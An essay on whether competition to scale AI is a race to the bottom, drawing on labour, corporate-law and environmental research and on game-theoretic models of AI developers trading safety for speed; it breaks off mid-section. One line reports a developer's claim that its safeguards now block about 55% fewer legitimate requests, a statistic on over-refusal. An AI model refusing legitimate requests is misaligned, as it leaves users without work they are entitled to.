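# Is the race to scale AI a race to the bottom? Judging AI competition by rights, labour and development

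## The argument against racing to scale, and the background to it

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build more capable artificial intelligence systems before their rivals do. Critics call it a race to the bottom because they say it weakens the rules and working conditions that protect people. They want governments and the public to judge it by how it affects rights, work and development. Others think moving fast will bring benefits in these areas, or that rivals could come to compete over safety and fairness instead.

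### What the competitors are building

Today's leading AI systems are general-purpose, so the same system can summarise a contract, write software and describe a photograph. Developers produce these skills by training a neural network, not by programming them in by hand. The network is a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers run text, images or sound through it, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connections a little. After a vast number of adjustments, the network holds patterns that also apply to material outside its training data.

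All this takes *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Scaling* means making systems more capable mainly by using more compute and data. A system's *capability* is what it can do, which in practice mostly means how it scores on tests. Scaling used to consist largely of building bigger models and training them on more data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it spend more compute on each answer by working through intermediate steps. Developers' demand for chips therefore now continues after training ends.

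Only a few companies can afford to build a leading system from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems of their time, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter mainly as owners of data centres, which they rent out. Politicians and the press usually describe the United States and China as the two rival states, though the European Union and India have ambitions of their own.

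*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of the end of October. That is roughly three times what they spent two years earlier, and most of it goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), which relays The New York Times. But on Fitzgerald's figures, only about 65% of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went to its cloud business, which also does things other than AI. The frontier developers also don't use all the AI hardware that this money buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, thinks that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere.

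Training compute is a better gauge of the race among frontier developers. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in November 2026 that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six times. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Frontier developers can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, but this is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

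The best-known trend in what AI systems can do comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them. METR records how long people need for a large set of tasks, then works out the longest task, measured by the time people need, that an AI system can complete at a fixed success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In METR's original chart that length doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR also had models design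 new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

### The argument in four premises

The argument against racing to scale is pieced together here from several writers' work. No single author sets it out in full, and not all of the writers it draws on would accept the full argument.

1. AI competitors compete mainly on the speed of scaling.
2. That competition pushes protections below the level that the competitors themselves, or the public, would choose.
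3. What matters about AI is its outcomes for people's rights, work and development.
4. It is possible to change what AI competitors compete on, so that rivals gain by improving those outcomes.

The conclusion is that governments and the public should judge AI competition by its outcomes and reorganise it around them. A *protection* here is any safeguard, legal standard or working condition that benefits others and takes a competitor time or money to provide. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and giving decent conditions to the people who screen its training data.

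The conclusion has two parts, which need different support. The first, that outcomes are the right test, needs only the premise that outcomes are what matters. An enthusiast for the race could accept this and expect the race to pass. The second, that the competition should be reorganised, holds only if the race does damage protections and rivals have something better to compete on. It also depends on an assumption missing from the four premises, that the change would not harm people more than it helps them. Anyone who believes that slower scaling means later cures will dispute this assumption.

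Gayatri Khandhadai, who heads technology and human rights at the advocacy group Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, makes the most direct charge that competition lowers protections. In *Why regulation is essential to tame tech's rush for AI* (Khandhadai, 2025), she attacks the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 for putting speed and market dominance first, and warns that other countries which copy it risk a race to the bottom in labour and environmental standards, dignity and privacy. Her evidence is her organisation's research on technology companies: content moderators traumatised by their work, algorithms that coerce workers deep in supply chains, and job sites that discriminate by race and gender. These harms are serious, but the evidence doesn't show that racing caused them. She traces them to business models that put growth ahead of responsibility, and a company without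 rivals might use the same model. Bengio and colleagues make a more guarded claim, that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management.

Khandhadai's case gives no way to tell apart two reasons why protections might be too low. The first is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. If a new data centre drives up electricity prices in the surrounding county, households there pay part of the cost of somebody else's AI system, and the owner has little reason to take that into account, even if it has no rivals. (Externalities can also be good, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download and strangers build on it.) The second reason is competition. A company that would like to test its models for longer may decide not to, because a rival that tests less will reach customers first. This is why the premise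 mentions both what the public would choose and what the competitors themselves would choose. A competition can fall short of the public's wishes while suiting every competitor, and whether that should count as a race to the bottom depends on conditions that need to be stated carefully.

The premise about outcomes depends on distinguishing inputs, outputs and outcomes, which people tend to blur when they talk about an AI race. *Inputs* are what goes into AI, such as money and compute. *Outputs* are what the resulting system can do, usually measured by test scores. *Outcomes* are changes in people's lives. If a hospital buys a system that reads X-rays, the price is an input and the system's accuracy on a set of test images is an output. The outcomes include whether patients start treatment sooner and what happens to the radiologists. By these definitions, capital spending and training compute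 are inputs, METR's task lengths are outputs, and none of the usual measures of who is ahead in AI is an outcome.

That matters more because outputs are not a good guide to outcomes. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to argue that benchmarks such as METR's badly overstate the length of task that AI handles in real research work, and that the overstatement is growing. His figures cover only what AI gets done inside those two companies, so they do not measure the outcomes that matter here, which are what other people gain or lose by it.

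Indexes that rank countries by their readiness for AI have a similar weakness. Chatham House, a London policy institute, examined these indexes in 2023. One of them, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, gave ten indicators equal weight, so a government could improve its ranking by publishing a national AI strategy, which counted for as much as the share of the population using the internet. Chatham House also criticized the race for AI more broadly, saying that it "valorizes raw scale" and ignores whether a country can use AI for the common good. It suggested considering other factors, such as the rule of law, economic equality and a free press.

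In *The AI Race* (2025), Daniel Uribe Terán of the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing states, argues from the same premise on behalf of poorer countries. He says that countries short of infrastructure and technical skill could end up on the margins of a competition whose terms others have set. He measures success by development goals, such as less poverty and better health and schooling. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This gap helps explain Uribe Terán's concern.

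The last premise, that rivals could gain by improving outcomes, has the weakest support in these sources. Khandhadai wants laws that oblige every AI company to look for harms and prevent them before a product reaches the market, which in her view would level the playing field between responsible companies and the rest. Such a *floor*, a minimum protection that every competitor must meet, keeps careful companies from losing out but doesn't make their care an advantage. She comes closer to the full premise when she says that leadership should be judged by who moves most responsibly, but she doesn't explain what would make companies want to win on those terms. Chatham House and Uribe Terán would rather have less of a race than a better one. Chatham House offers new criteria for the race but also doubts that AI development should be framed as one, because people who assume it is a race find it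 hard to ask whether winning would be good for everyone. Uribe Terán concludes that countries should move beyond geopolitical competition towards cooperation.

### Do they really compete on scale?

The first premise remains, and it is a factual claim. There was a good deal of evidence for it in November 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records, and Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max during the same period. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model capability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A cluster of releases shows haste to release, which is not quite the same as haste to scale, but the companies' spending also supports the premise. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon,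 Meta and Oracle put $556.9 billion into capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash that their businesses generated, as Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) relays from a Reuters analysis. Spending more than they generated suggests that they consider the race a priority.

They also compete on price. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Eight days later, OpenAI set the same prices for its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Meanwhile, Meta released a model for repetitive work at ten cents per million tokens read, and Baidu also released a cheaper model. Many customers evidently don't want to pay for the best model. Still, competing on price isn't really an alternative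 to scaling, because a company that sells cheap answers to millions of people needs the data centres to produce them.

The evidence that companies compete on reliability is thinner, and it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor's did. If the figure is right, customers are getting a more dependable product. But the same commercial pressure could lead a company to loosen safeguards that were working.

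A more radical objection is that the United States and China are not in the same race. A 2026 opinion piece in the progressive outlet Common Dreams argues that American companies pursue artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as able as people at most mental work, while Chinese developers concentrate on robots and on AI built into products. The piece is a polemic against new data centres, and its evidence about China's priorities is slight because it relies on a remark by one Chinese policy researcher, which the piece itself calls debatable. It also grants that the latest Chinese language model outperforms leading American ones, but explains this as incidental to China's real aim. That may be right, but Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max in the same market as the American flagships and at far lower prices. American companies also work on robotics, and Google DeepMind's robotics model is sorting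 parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

It is still plausible that the two countries differ in emphasis, and they are not the only ones. Uribe Terán recounts that at the Paris summit of February 2025, the US vice-president warned that regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, the president of the European Commission wanted Europe to lead in applying AI to particular industries, and India's prime minister asked for open systems and fair access to compute. So the claim that competitors race mainly on the speed of scaling fits the leading American companies fairly well, if "mainly" leaves room for competition on price, but it fits states less well.

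That may matter less than it seems to. The Common Dreams piece complains that talk of "helping China" is used to dismiss environmental reviews and questions about water and electricity. If that is right, the belief in a race causes the damage. An American official who skips a review for fear of falling behind has lowered a protection, whatever China's developers are trying to build.

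## What makes a competition a race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each rival gains by lowering protections and the others follow, until protections are lower than the rivals or the public would choose. One official skipping one review does not meet that definition. Lawyers and economists developed the idea long before AI, while arguing over company law and factory conditions. They still disagree about how often such races happen, even where the records go back decades.

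### From company charters to factories

*Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) traces the reasoning back to at least 1788, when the French statesman Jacques Necker set out its basic logic. The classic American statement is *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (Brandeis, 1933), written when six of his Supreme Court colleagues struck down a Florida tax on chain stores in Liggett v. Lee. Brandeis defended the tax, which rose with the number of shops in a chain, by explaining how American states had come to let corporations grow so large.

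Brandeis described the competition among US states to attract incorporations as a race "not of diligence but of laxity" (FindLaw). New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and then at $5 million. New Jersey had looser laws and was the first state to give companies a general power to own shares in other companies. By his account, businesses began to incorporate in New Jersey while operating elsewhere. New York removed its cap in 1890, after losing companies this way. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. Even so, 1,336 companies incorporated in New Jersey in the first seven months of 1899. New York revised its law again in 1901, and Massachusetts followed in 1903.

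Louis Brandeis didn't write "race to the bottom", though people often credit him with the phrase. The law professor William Cary came closer in 1974 with "race for the bottom", in an article about Delaware, which had by then replaced New Jersey as the favourite legal home of large companies. According to Ahdieh (2012), Cary complained that states attracted companies by weakening shareholders' protection against managers. He wanted federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied that competition among states was a race to the top because it gave shareholders the law they wanted.

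Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, argues that whether the race goes to the top or the bottom depends on who inside the company chooses the law, and has almost nothing to do with competition between states. Managers who can choose alone may pick a law that protects their jobs at the shareholders' expense. But a listed company normally needs a shareholder vote to move to another state, and founders who are about to sell shares have reason to choose a law that buyers will pay for. Kahan considers the extreme version of Cary's claim plainly false, because at the real bottom managers would have taken all of the shareholders' wealth. He calls the evidence on milder versions "almost necessarily inconclusive".

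By the 1990s people were having the same argument about trade. Supporters of labour standards in the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that countries with weak standards had an unfair advantage and would drive down standards elsewhere. Heintz (2019) explains that a country that raises its standards alone risks becoming less competitive, so all countries settle on low standards even if all would be better off with high ones. In *The Economic Rationale for International Labor Rights*, Scherrer concludes that developing countries can raise their standards only through multilateral agreement.

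### Four conditions

These debates suggest four conditions for a race to the bottom.

1. Protections cost something to the party that provides them.
2. A party that cuts them comes out ahead, even after counting what the cut costs it.
3. Customers or capital move to whoever cuts, so that parties who hold out lose.
4. No floor binds, meaning that no minimum stops the cutting before it does harm.

Any of the four can fail. Some protections pay for themselves. Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, give the example of better lighting, which can both spare workers' eyesight and raise their output. An employer has no reason to cut such protections. Cutting protections can also backfire. Martin and Maskus (1999), in *Core Labor Standards and Competitiveness*, argue that discriminating against some workers reduces an export industry's employment and output, making it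 less competitive. They expect much the same where employers abuse their power over the labour market.

The third condition is less demanding than it looks, because belief alone can satisfy it. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, point out that if politicians think lower standards attract investment, they may race to lower them even if no investment arrives. A floor can work even when it is only a threat. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that Delaware's main competitor is the federal government, which takes over company law on big issues or might do so if Delaware goes too far.

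Even when all four conditions hold, falling protections are not always a loss. A rule may cost companies a great deal and protect hardly anyone, and competition that weakens such a rule does some good. That's why the definition includes a benchmark, the level of protection that the rivals or the public would choose. Im and McLaren (2021) similarly describe the charge against globalisation as a claim that governments choose weaker standards than is optimal. Anyone who makes that charge needs some idea of the right level, which a fall in protections doesn't provide.

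### Who loses

A race to the bottom can harm the rivals, the public or both. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep or cut a protection. The table below lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the protection, A gets 4 by cutting it and 3 by keeping it. If B cuts it, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. Whatever B does, A does better by cutting, and the same is true for B. So both cut and get 2, when they would each have got 3 if both had kept the protection. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and a race with this structure can be called *self-defeating*. For example, two manufacturers might shorten their safety tests to win customers from each other. In the end neither gains customers, and both have to deal with the resulting accidents.

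The next example adds the people who live downstream from two factories. The protection is a filter for waste water, and the third number is the payoff to these outsiders.

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3, outsiders 6 | 2, 5, outsiders 3 |
| **A cuts** | 5, 2, outsiders 3 | 4, 4, outsiders 0 |

In a *race at others' expense*, each company again does better by cutting, whatever the other does. But this time both end up with 4 points instead of 3, and the people downstream lose all 6 of theirs. The total falls from 12 to 8.

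The two races need different remedies. In the self-defeating race, A and B both want an agreement to keep the protection, but they need a way to enforce it because each could still get 4 by cheating. In the race at others' expense, they have no reason to make such an agreement, and if they negotiated, they would choose to cut the protection.

Competitors might even agree not to improve. Suppose customers begin to pay extra for clean production. A company that installed a filter could then win business, and its rival would have to follow. An agreement to leave the filters out would spare them both the expense. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler in a similar way. The three carmakers had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, and they agreed not to compete on using it.

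One way to tell the races apart is to imagine that both companies have the same owner. In the self-defeating race, the owner would keep the protection at both factories, since 3 and 3 give the highest total. In the race at others' expense, the owner would cut it at both even without a rival, because the harm falls on other people. Rivalry still makes it harder for managers who care about the people downstream to protect them. They might accept 3 rather than 4 for those people's sake, but if the rival cuts its protection, they get only 2.

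Real competitions usually mix the two, and much depends on who counts as a racer. Heintz treats labour standards as a prisoner's dilemma between countries, which makes sense if each government cares about its workers. If a government cares mainly about factory owners, its workers are outsiders. In AI, a disaster that turned the public against the technology would hurt every developer, so developers have some reason to agree on testing. They have much less to lose from poor conditions among the people who screen their training data, so an agreement among developers may well leave those workers out.

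### Arms races, patent races and price wars

People often use "race to the bottom" loosely for any competition they dislike. In an *arms race*, each side adds weapons because the other does, and both may end up poorer and no safer, but protections needn't fall. Nuclear testing is a hard case because the United States and the Soviet Union exposed people to fallout from atmospheric tests while they built up their arsenals. The arms race proved separable from the race to the bottom, since both countries kept testing underground and building more weapons after a 1963 treaty ended their atmospheric tests.

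In a *patent race*, most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. This can waste money on duplicated research, but it lowers protections only if skipping them saves time. The race for a Covid-19 vaccine is a hard case. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large-scale trials had shown that it worked. A month later the heads of nine Western drug companies, which were still racing each other, publicly promised not to seek approval without such trials. Russia had removed a protection, but the risk it guarded against didn't materialise, as Sputnik V later did well in a large trial.

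*Price competition* usually benefits customers and harms only less efficient sellers. Whether it counts as a race to the bottom depends on where the savings come from. When British supermarkets cut the price of bananas in 2003, the campaign group Banana Link accused them of leading a race to the bottom, saying that growers were losing jobs and paying less attention to social and environmental agreements. A shopper couldn't tell from the price whether the supermarket had accepted a smaller profit or the grower had cut corners. Customers can't tell from the falling price of AI models where those savings come from either.

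### The California effect

Competition can also strengthen protections. The political scientist David Vogel called this the *California effect* in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers couldn't afford to give up the Californian market, so they built cleaner cars. Federal law let other states adopt California's limits, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national ones. Vogel saw a similar effect in Europe. German carmakers that already built cars to strict American standards had less to fear from strict European rules than rivals that sold mostly at home.

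The effect begins when a large market sets a strict rule on what companies may sell there. Companies comply because leaving would cost them more. Making one version of the product is often cheaper than making two, so they may sell the strict version elsewhere as well. Having already paid to comply, they have less reason to oppose the rule in other places, and may even lobby for it, since it would burden their rivals more. The process can stall at any step. For example, if a company can cheaply make a second version, customers outside the large market may never get the protection.

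Cars are a good example because exhaust limits are a *product rule*, which applies to the thing sold, so a company can't escape them by moving its factory. A *process rule* covers how the thing is made, such as working hours or building safety, and normally applies only where the factory is. A company can avoid it by moving production to another country and still sell to the same customers. Process rules are also harder to enforce on imports, because customs officers can test a car's exhaust but can't tell from a shirt whether the factory had fire exits.

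The garment trade shows how this works. The Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,136 workers, and Bangladesh then enforced its safety rules more strictly. Im and McLaren cite a German press commentary which claimed that Western companies were then placing orders in Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia instead. This is one commentator's account, and companies may have had other reasons to leave a country where a factory had just collapsed. Still, carmakers could not avoid California's stricter exhaust limit by moving production elsewhere.

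Governments can make a process rule work more like a product rule by tying the right to sell to compliance. A "social clause" in world trade agreements would have done this. Attempts to introduce one have failed so far, as Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi note, but many smaller trade deals contain labour provisions. Importers can also put pressure on their suppliers. Davies and Vadlamannati cite a 2009 study by Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash that found a California effect in labour standards, with better practices spreading from importing countries to the countries that supply them.

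AI has both kinds of protection. A European rule on what a chatbot may do would apply to every chatbot sold in Europe, wherever its developer is based. A rule on how people who screen training data are treated applies where they work, and a developer can move that work abroad without customers noticing. Safety testing is in between. A government can demand test results before a model goes on sale, but that rule wouldn't cover a model the developer uses only internally.

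### What the labour and environmental evidence shows

Before the mid-2000s, researchers had little systematic data on how well countries respected workers' rights. Gardiner (2002) describes a survey by the Stanford economist Robert Flanagan that found neither a race to the bottom in labour standards nor a competitive advantage for the countries with the lowest standards. Better data later led several studies to the opposite conclusion.

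The 2011 draft by Davies and Vadlamannati, for example, covers 148 countries from 1985 to 2002 and uses an index of collective labour rights, such as the rights to organise, bargain and strike. The index combines 37 types of violation, which its creators collected from the US State Department, the International Labour Organization and trade unions. For each country and year, Davies and Vadlamannati calculated the average score of all the other countries, giving larger economies more weight. They then tested whether a country's own score moved with that average, after allowing for factors such as economic growth, openness to trade and democracy.

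When all other countries lowered their labour rights by one point, a country lowered its own by about 0.41 points. A typical fall elsewhere (one standard deviation) was associated with a 3.8% cut at home. The effect was stronger for the enforcement of labour laws than for the laws themselves, which suggests that governments compete by enforcing their laws less. It was also strongest among countries whose standards were already weak, where the cut was 5.1%. The published version of the study, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years and reaches the same main conclusions.

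These numbers show that countries moved together, which they would also do in a race to the top. Davies and Vadlamannati call it a race to the bottom because rights were falling over the period. Their result is therefore sensitive to how they account for changes over time. The draft assumes a steady trend over the years. When they adjusted for each year separately instead, the effect changed sign and became implausibly large: a one-point fall elsewhere went with a rise of nearly six points at home. They argue that this is an artefact, because the method necessarily compares a country with strong rights to a weaker group of others. They may be right, but some common cause may instead have pushed rights down everywhere.

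Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi object that the earlier studies mix countries' responses to falling standards among their competitors with their responses to rising ones. Only a response to falling standards is evidence of a race to the bottom. They therefore looked at whether countries cut workers' rights after their main competitors did. They also defined competitors more carefully, as countries that export similar goods in large quantities. One earlier study had used such broad categories that an exporter of wood products could count as a close rival of a steel exporter. In two samples covering most of the world's countries over nearly three decades, they found no evidence that competition for exports had caused a race to the bottom.

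That seriously weakens the claim about trade, but it doesn't refute Davies and Vadlamannati, who studied competition for foreign investment. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi say their finding may not apply to investment. They also discuss *regulatory chill*, in which competition stops protections from rising without pushing them down. This is harder to detect because it requires evidence of laws that governments would have passed without the competition. It could matter a lot for AI, where many protections don't exist yet and so can't fall.

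Research on environmental standards has the same problem. Davies and Vadlamannati report that studies of environmental policy tend to find patterns that fit a race to the bottom, but that many cover only rich countries or US states. Such patterns are weak evidence if they would fit a race to the top equally well. In 2007, the political scientist David Konisky tested the direction of competition between US states, using data on how they enforced federal pollution law between 1985 and 2000. He found that states reacted to their competitors, but without the particular downward pull that a race to the bottom implies.

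Competition may lower protections in some countries and raise them in others. Im and McLaren built a mathematical model in which companies spread tasks across countries and each government sets standards for working conditions. Better conditions make workers happier but raise costs. In the model, countries that open up to trade choose stricter standards than they would in isolation, because trade makes people richer and richer people care more about their working conditions. But when more countries join the world economy, standards fall in countries whose workers have similar skills to the newcomers' and rise in countries whose workers have very different ones. Some empirical evidence also suggests that similarity matters. When South Korea sharply raised its minimum wage in 2017 and 2018, Korean companies with foreign subsidiaries moved work to those in East Asia but not to those on other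 continents.

The model also implies that governments set standards too strictly, because foreign customers bear part of the cost. That conclusion assumes that competition for workers already makes employers offer the best mix of pay and conditions, which seems unlikely when an employer hides a danger or its workers have nowhere else to go. The point about similarity doesn't obviously depend on that assumption, and it fits the finding that labour competition was fiercest among countries with weak standards. The leading AI developers are much more alike than most countries are. They sell similar models to the same customers, often at similar prices. Im and McLaren modelled countries, so their result may not apply to companies, but if it does, the pressure to weaken protections should be strongest among these developers.

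## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

Closely matched rivals also come under the most pressure in one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. In a formal model, researchers represent the competitors with a few numbers and calculate what each would do in its own interest. Such a model can show whether racing leads competitors to cut corners under stated assumptions, and how much the result depends on each assumption, but it can't be used to forecast what OpenAI or Alibaba will do next.

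### How a small lead makes the winner careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing, and it ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

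Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can draw level by lowering its own safety to *s* − *D*, and the slightest further cut puts it in front. Its chance of success would then be about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. The runner-up is indifferent when

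*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader's safety is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. If the leader were more careful than *D*/*e*, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the equation, which follows from their definitions.

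With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. In the close race, the expected payoff is 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the runner-up. Both would have done better by committing to complete safety. The leader would still have won, with a payoff of 1, and the runner-up would have got 0.5.

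Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, one team's natural advantage can be up to twice what the other could gain by dropping every precaution. In that case, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows all capabilities. Adding a third team raises these chances to 33%, 50% and 53%. A team that knows it is neck and neck can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race, while a team that knows nothing must weigh a slightly better chance of winning against extra danger in every case where it would have won anyway.

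The teams in this model choose once and then the race ends, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can react to their rivals.

### When speed is better for both racers

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and three co-authors published a model in 2020 in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model's payoffs for a single round. The companies share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. A safe company moves at speed 1 and pays 1 for its precautions, while an unsafe company moves at speed 1.5 and pays nothing. The table shows what a company earns in the round.

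| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1 | 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| **Company is unsafe** | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4 × 1.5/3 = 2 |

During the race, a company earns more by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe companies earn 2 each and two safe ones earn only 1 each, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Any reason for caution must come from the end of the race, when the first company to finish wins a prize and an unsafe company loses everything with probability *p*.

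If the prize is much larger than the payoffs from the rounds, Han and his co-authors' model has three ranges of the risk *p*. The model measures earnings per round, so finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. If the whole prize is worth 1 at safe speed, two safe companies get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.75 × (1 − *p*) each. When an unsafe company races a safe one, the unsafe company gets 1.5 × (1 − *p*) and the safe one gets nothing.

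- When *p* is below about 33%, two unsafe companies do better than two safe ones, so speed is better for everyone in the race.
- When *p* is between about 33% and 78%, both companies would be better off safe, but unsafe development takes over. At 50%, two safe companies get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones 0.375, but a company that is unsafe alone gets 0.75.
- When *p* is above about 78%, safe development takes over.

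The upper boundary depends on the assumption that companies copy whichever behaviour earns more when safe and unsafe rivals are equally common.

The lowest range is a problem for the argument against racing, because there the two companies drop their precautions and both end up better off. A 30% chance of losing a product may be a sensible risk for its owner, but the model leaves out anyone else the failure might hurt.

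### Whether rivals can slow down by themselves

The risk of a disaster that would ruin the whole industry gives rivals a shared reason for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when that reason is strong enough to hold firms back without government enforcement. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm moves ahead of safety knowledge, and a wider gap never makes it less likely. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*.

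The outcome depends on whether a suitable average of the disaster rate over the race falls below, between or above two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is how much faster profits grow if both firms race than if both keep pace with safety. If the average is below this cutoff, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown, since either would gain by racing. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth that a firm gives up by slowing while its rival races on. If the average is above this cutoff, racing all the time is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

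Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This 1.5% difference, though small, is enough to deter the leader from slowing down first.

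The firms can hold to a slower pace if each expects that, should it race, the other will race forever. This threat works only if they notice each other's cheating, which is harder when AI companies have internal models more advanced than the ones they have released, as they often do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before a new model becomes public. If the risk is intermediate, pacing survives only when the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. If the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any delay.

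Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), makes stopping permanent and looks at trust. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop at or before a definite point. If detection is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is middling, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for it to stop first. Early stopping becomes possible again only once detection is very fast.

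Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information need not conflict with this, because it concerns a different kind of information. In their model, teams learn who is ahead but cannot respond to each other's conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down and can match what it does. A public ranking of AI models mostly shows who is ahead, while inspectors who check how much compute a developer is using for training would reveal more about whether it has slowed down.

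### Three developers and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much competition speeds up AI development. Its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The scenario runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and its main features come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, three companies make this progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe. Gan assumes that each company devotes half its compute to making its models more capable, then sets the strength of commercial competition so that racing developers choose this share. The 18 months is therefore an assumption of the model.

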